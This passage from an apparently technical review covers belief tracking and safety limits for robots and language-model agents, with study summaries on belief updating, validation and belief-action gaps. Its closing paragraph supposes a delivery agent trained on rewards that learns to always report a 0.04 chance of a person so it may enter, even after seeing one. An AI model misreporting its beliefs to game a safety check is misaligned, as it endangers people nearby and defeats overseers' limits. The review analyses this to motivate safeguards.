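The robot can find some of these errors by checking its predictions. Its model predicts about 71 "empty" reports in 100 deliveries, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the faulty camera gives about 56. But a good camera would also give 56 if the bay were occupied 41 percent of the time. The robot can tell these explanations apart by looking twice at the same bay. The two reports agree 74.5 percent of the time if the camera is 85 percent accurate and 52 percent of the time if it is 60 percent accurate, however often the bay is occupied. However, if a crate blocks the view on both looks, the reports will agree more often and the camera will seem more accurate than it is.

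A more cautious designer could include the camera's accuracy in the hidden state. If accuracies of 85 and 60 percent are equally likely, the probability of a person after one "empty" report is 0.087, and the limit forbids entry. But this protects only against possibilities the designer thought to include. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* uses the term "state-space risk" for the danger that the model's states leave out something important, such as the crate. A better belief update cannot remove this risk, because every later calculation uses the same incomplete list of states.

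### Errors in the update

An approximate update can also undermine a rule when the model is correct. As calculated earlier, a filter with 100 particles has a 46 percent chance of losing every "occupied" particle when it resamples after two "empty" reports. Under a limit of 0.05 this does no immediate damage, since the correct probability is 0.0077 and the robot may enter anyway. The stricter zero-probability rule should still forbid entry, but it permits entry if no "occupied" particles are left, because the robot's belief then gives harm a probability of exactly zero.

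More computing reduces the problem. With 1,000 particles, the chance of losing them all falls to about 0.04 percent. However, more computing would not correct an error in the camera's assumed accuracy.

Programming mistakes can also make the belief wrong. *Belief-State Engine* reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left out the prediction step, which accounts for changes in the world between observations. Suppose the robot gets an "empty" report and then waits a minute, during which someone steps into an empty bay with probability 0.05. The correct probability that someone is in the bay rises from 0.042 to 0.090. A robot that skips the prediction step still uses 0.042 and drives in.

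Tests can miss this mistake if the hidden state does not change while the agent gathers evidence. In the paper's tiger problem, the tiger does not move while the agent listens, so leaving out the prediction step made no difference to the belief. The agent chose the right door in 23 of 25 runs without the step and in 21 of 25 with it.

### Training a policy to follow rules about knowledge

Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, train policies to follow "epistemic" rules, which concern what an agent must know before it acts. Their example is a household robot that must make sure its owner does not leave home without the things they need. It should find the owner, ask about their plans and fetch, say, keys and an umbrella. Rewarding the robot for bringing the right things does not ensure that it asks. If other observations predict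 when the owner needs an umbrella, a robot trained by reinforcement learning may never ask.

A belief-space planner can follow such a rule by construction. But running one on a robot means estimating a belief from raw sensor data and replanning quickly, which takes a lot of engineering. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore plan in advance, in a simulator, and train a policy to imitate the plans:

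1. The planner represents its belief with particles. It assumes that the thing it is looking for is in the most likely place and plans to look there. If it finds nothing, it updates its belief and plans again.
2. The planner's runs become training data. One neural network learns to choose the next task from the whole history of observations and actions, and another learns to control the robot's movements.
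3. The trained policy then attempts tasks itself. If it succeeds in at most 1.1 times as many steps as the planner, its own run joins the training data. Otherwise the planner's run does, provided that the planner succeeded.

(The paper's pseudocode has the comparison in the last step the wrong way round, so it would accept any successful run longer than the planner's.)

Most steps in a run continue the current task, so a network trained on the average error over all steps tends to keep doing the same task. Christoffersen and colleagues add a second average over only the steps where the task changes. In a run of 100 steps with four changes, this raises the weight of each change from 0.01 to 0.26.

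The finished policy acts on raw images. Whatever it has learned about the hidden state is stored somewhere in the network's memory, and the policy outputs no probability that anyone could compare with a limit.

### A bound on replanning

A planner that always expects to find things in the most likely place will often be wrong and might have to replan indefinitely. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that it will not if four assumptions hold:

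- The hidden fact never changes.
- An observation either reveals the fact exactly or shows nothing.
- The planner can always make a new plan from wherever the robot has ended up.
- Every plan made under uncertainty checks possibilities that are still open and that had a total probability of at least δ at the start.

Each failed plan rules out at least δ of the original probability, which totals 1, so the planner replans at most 1/δ + 1 times, with 1/δ rounded up. For the planner in the experiments, δ is 1/6, so the limit is seven.

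The proof does not cover the loading bay, where the camera makes mistakes and the robot can never be certain. It also excludes tasks in which searching one place makes it impossible to search another. The bound applies only to the planner, not to the trained policy that the robot runs.

### The Scavenger tests

Christoffersen and colleagues test the policy in Scavenger, a simulated treasure hunt. The agent starts in a random room of a floorplan with three to six rooms. A circle, a square and a triangle are marked on the floor, and a hint somewhere in the building identifies the right one. The agent has to find the hint, go to that marker and "guess". It fails if it hits a wall, guesses wrongly or guesses before it has found the hint. The hint is a picture in one version and a written command in the other.

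The trained policy succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in both versions. Neither of two reinforcement learning agents exceeded 5 percent, although they had at least 50 percent more simulated steps and a reward for getting closer to the right target. One of them found the hint nearly every time but never learned to use it to choose a marker. That agent would have satisfied a rule that required only looking for the hint.

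The comparison tells us more about the value of the planner's examples than about reinforcement learning in general. The trained policy and the other agents all learned with PPO, but the trained policy could copy complete solutions that the others had to discover. Christoffersen and colleagues also ran each method with only one random seed, so smaller differences between versions of their own method may be due to chance.

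Scavenger counts an early guess as a failure even if it is right, as a blind guess would be a third of the time. This tests the epistemic rule properly, since a reward based only on results would count a lucky guess as a success. The rule is easy to check because the hint is always correct, so seeing it is enough to know the answer. Checking a limit of 0.05 with a noisy camera would require calculating the correct belief at each entry.

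The trained policy's success rate fell from 80 percent in buildings with 8 rooms to 50 percent with 12 and 36 percent with 18. Each figure comes from 50 runs and has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points. The policy succeeded more than 60 percent of the time with deliberately vague commands, such as one that described the triangle as a capital A without its crossbar. The paper describes the policy as reliably compliant even in unfamiliar floorplans, which is hard to reconcile with the 36 percent success rate in 18-room buildings. The success rate combines all the requirements, so it does not show how many failures were early guesses and how many were collisions with walls.

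These tests measure how often the policy complied but do not guarantee that it will. Christoffersen and colleagues leave a formal certificate for the trained policy to future work. In the meantime, a designer could calculate a belief alongside the policy and block any guess that comes too early. But this would require much of the work that training the policy was supposed to avoid.

### Giving a language model an explicit belief

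Agents built on language models usually choose their actions based on a growing text record of what has happened. Two records that support the same belief can be worded differently and lead to different actions. *Belief-State Engine* addresses this by updating the belief in a separate program. At each step, the program applies Bayes' rule using a model that the designer supplies. It then gives the language model a list of states and their probabilities instead of the text record.

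The paper proves that the combined agent is a valid policy for the belief MDP, so its actions depend on the past only through the belief. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model chooses good actions.

The experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared this agent with two others. The "reactive" agent saw only the latest observation, and the "text-belief" agent kept a summary of its beliefs in ordinary language. In the tiger problem, the agent with the engine chose the right door in 38 of 40 runs, and the other two chose it in 32 runs each. The agent with the engine listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door, while the others opened one immediately.

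This result is weaker than it looks. In a separate comparison with the same prompt and settings, the engine chose correctly in only 21 of 25 runs (84 percent), about what an agent would achieve by trusting a single report. The 95 percent confidence intervals for average reward also overlap, and all of them include zero. The text-belief agent's recorded belief was always 50–50, which is also the value the scoring program assigned when it could not read a summary, so it is unclear whether this agent had a usable belief to compare.

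The other task was a simulated attack on a network of six computers, each either vulnerable or secure. The agent could scan a computer, with some chance of error, or try to break in. Average rewards were −2.8 with the engine, −5.4 for the reactive agent and 7.9 for the text-belief agent, with intervals too wide to separate them. The prompt may have been part of the problem. An example prompt in the paper tells the language model to maximise expected immediate reward, which assigns no value to information. An agent following this instruction would still listen in the tiger problem, because opening a door after one report has an expected reward of −6.5 and listening has a reward of −1. In the network task, the reward is −0.5 for scanning and −0.1 for waiting, so the agent would never scan.

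The abstract describes six baselines, ten ablations (tests that change one part of the system) and a replication on another model. For budget reasons, the authors ran only two baselines and three ablations, and did not run the replication. The missing baselines include the standard planners QMDP and POMCP. A standard solver can find the best policy for the tiger problem from the same belief and model, so the experiments do not show what the language model adds.

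One ablation shows that the belief affected the agent's actions. When the authors stopped the engine from using observations, the belief stayed at 50–50. The agent listened 19 times on average and ran out of time in 23 of 25 runs.

### Beliefs without probabilities

Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, use a simpler kind of belief for robots that move objects. Each relevant fact, such as "this drawer is empty", is known to be true, known to be false or unknown. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, fills in the facts it can determine from the robot's camera images. A planner then works towards a goal stated in terms of what the robot knows. If the plan depends on an unknown fact, the planner can include an action to find out, such as opening the drawer. It assumes whichever result suits its plan, and plans again if the robot finds something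 else.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks built from real photographs, with 10 runs per task. They compared it with three other ways of planning with the same type of model, and with random actions. In the drawer task, the robot has to find and remove whatever is inside. In the weighing task, it has to find sealed boxes, weigh them and throw away the empty ones, which takes at least 14 steps.

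| Task | Explicit belief | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move cups that are in plain view | 100% | 100% |
| Clean out a drawer | 80% | 10% |
| Sort boxes by weight | 70% | 0% |

The advantage appears only when something is hidden, although the alternatives took longer even with the cups in view because they often checked things they could already see. Zhao and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot that had to inspect cups from above and discard the empty ones, but they did not report a success rate.

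This kind of belief suits rules such as "do not throw away a cup unless you know it is empty". Such a belief cannot express a limit of 0.05, because "unknown" covers every probability between 0 and 1. The planner also assumes that perception is always accurate. At the loading bay, one "empty" report would make "the bay is empty" a known fact. Even the zero-probability rule would then let the robot drive in, although the chance that a person was there was still 4.2 percent.

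### Checking an agent's beliefs

*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* proposes checking an agent's beliefs, forecasts, decisions and objective separately, because good results can hide bad beliefs. Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 0.2 happen 20 percent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a robot that never looked and always gave a probability of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated at the loading bay.

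The proposal therefore also uses scoring rules. The Brier score takes the difference between each state's probability and the truth (1 for the actual state and 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. The robot that never looks scores 0.32 on average. One look with an 85 percent accurate camera lowers this to 0.20. If the camera is only 60 percent accurate but the robot still assumes 85 percent, the score is 0.41, which is worse than not looking.

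Calculating these scores requires knowing afterwards whether the bay was occupied. If the robot could find out only by driving in, it would have to hit someone to learn that a person was there. Its designer therefore needs to test it in bays whose contents someone has already checked.

In the paper's example, a language model estimated the probability that the economy was in each of five states, and a program used those probabilities to choose investments. Nobody could observe the true state, so the probabilities had to be checked against states inferred from later market returns. The table compares the model's average probability for each state with how often that state occurred over 18 periods. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the average probability were right.

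| State | Average belief | Frequency | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI boom | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Soft landing | 0.075 | 0.222 | 0.018 |
| Inflation shock | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.984 |
| Recession | 0.136 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Crisis | 0.550 | 0.333 | 0.065 |

The model appears to have been too pessimistic. The largest gap is for "crisis", but with so few periods, there is stronger evidence that the model underestimated the two favourable states. The paper suggests that "crisis" included several kinds of uncertainty for which the model had no separate state. The investments still had the best return relative to risk of the six strategies compared, so checking only the results would not have revealed a problem with the beliefs.

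### Does the stated belief drive the action?

A language model can also output probabilities for its beliefs when prompted. Even if these are accurate, they may be only weakly related to its choices. A limit on these stated beliefs would then not limit what the model does.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's decisions match its stated beliefs by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another. They first check whether the stated probability includes all the model's information relevant to the decision. If it does, then given that probability, the model's choice should provide no further information about the truth. They also check whether the model shifts towards actions suited to a state as its stated probability of that state rises.

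Suppose an agent at the loading bay always states a 0.2 probability that a person is present, but enters 90 percent of the empty bays and 30 percent of the occupied ones. A person is present in 8 percent of the bays it enters and 64 percent of those it avoids. The agent fails the first check because it acts on information that its stated belief leaves out. The second check is needed because an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would pass the first.

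Yamin and colleagues applied these tests to medical diagnosis tasks in four settings. The models' decisions revealed information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, but the difference was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of the beliefs that explain a model's choices, especially when the model is highly capable.

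*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports less encouraging results for language models in games where players have hidden information. If everyone plays an equilibrium strategy, the correct belief follows from Bayes' rule. The models' stated beliefs differed from it by an average of 0.25 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than if they had never updated. Where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, they matched the stated beliefs only somewhat more often than chance for Qwen and Mistral, and no more often than chance for OLMo. Differences in wording between the question about beliefs and the request for an action may explain part of the mismatch.

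In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's belief from its internal activity, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The "belief–action gap" is the value the model loses by not taking the best action for its own belief. Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the belief read by the probes was less precise after reasoning. In three examples, the model correctly reported that its way was blocked and then tried to go that way.

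The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of new actions before reasoning and 45 percent after, while random guessing among four directions would give 25 percent. The model could also see the whole grid, so the experiment tests whether it uses what it has been shown, not how it handles a hidden state.

Training could widen the difference between stated and actual beliefs. Yamin and colleagues warn that it may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. Suppose a delivery agent has to state the probability that a person is present, may enter only if its answer is below 0.05, and learns from rewards for deliveries. It can get more reward by always answering 0.04. To keep its probability low, an exact Bayesian robot has to avoid looking, but this agent can look, see a person and still answer 0.04. Calculating the belief in a separate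 program would prevent this, provided the program gets the camera's reports directly and has the right figure for the camera's accuracy.
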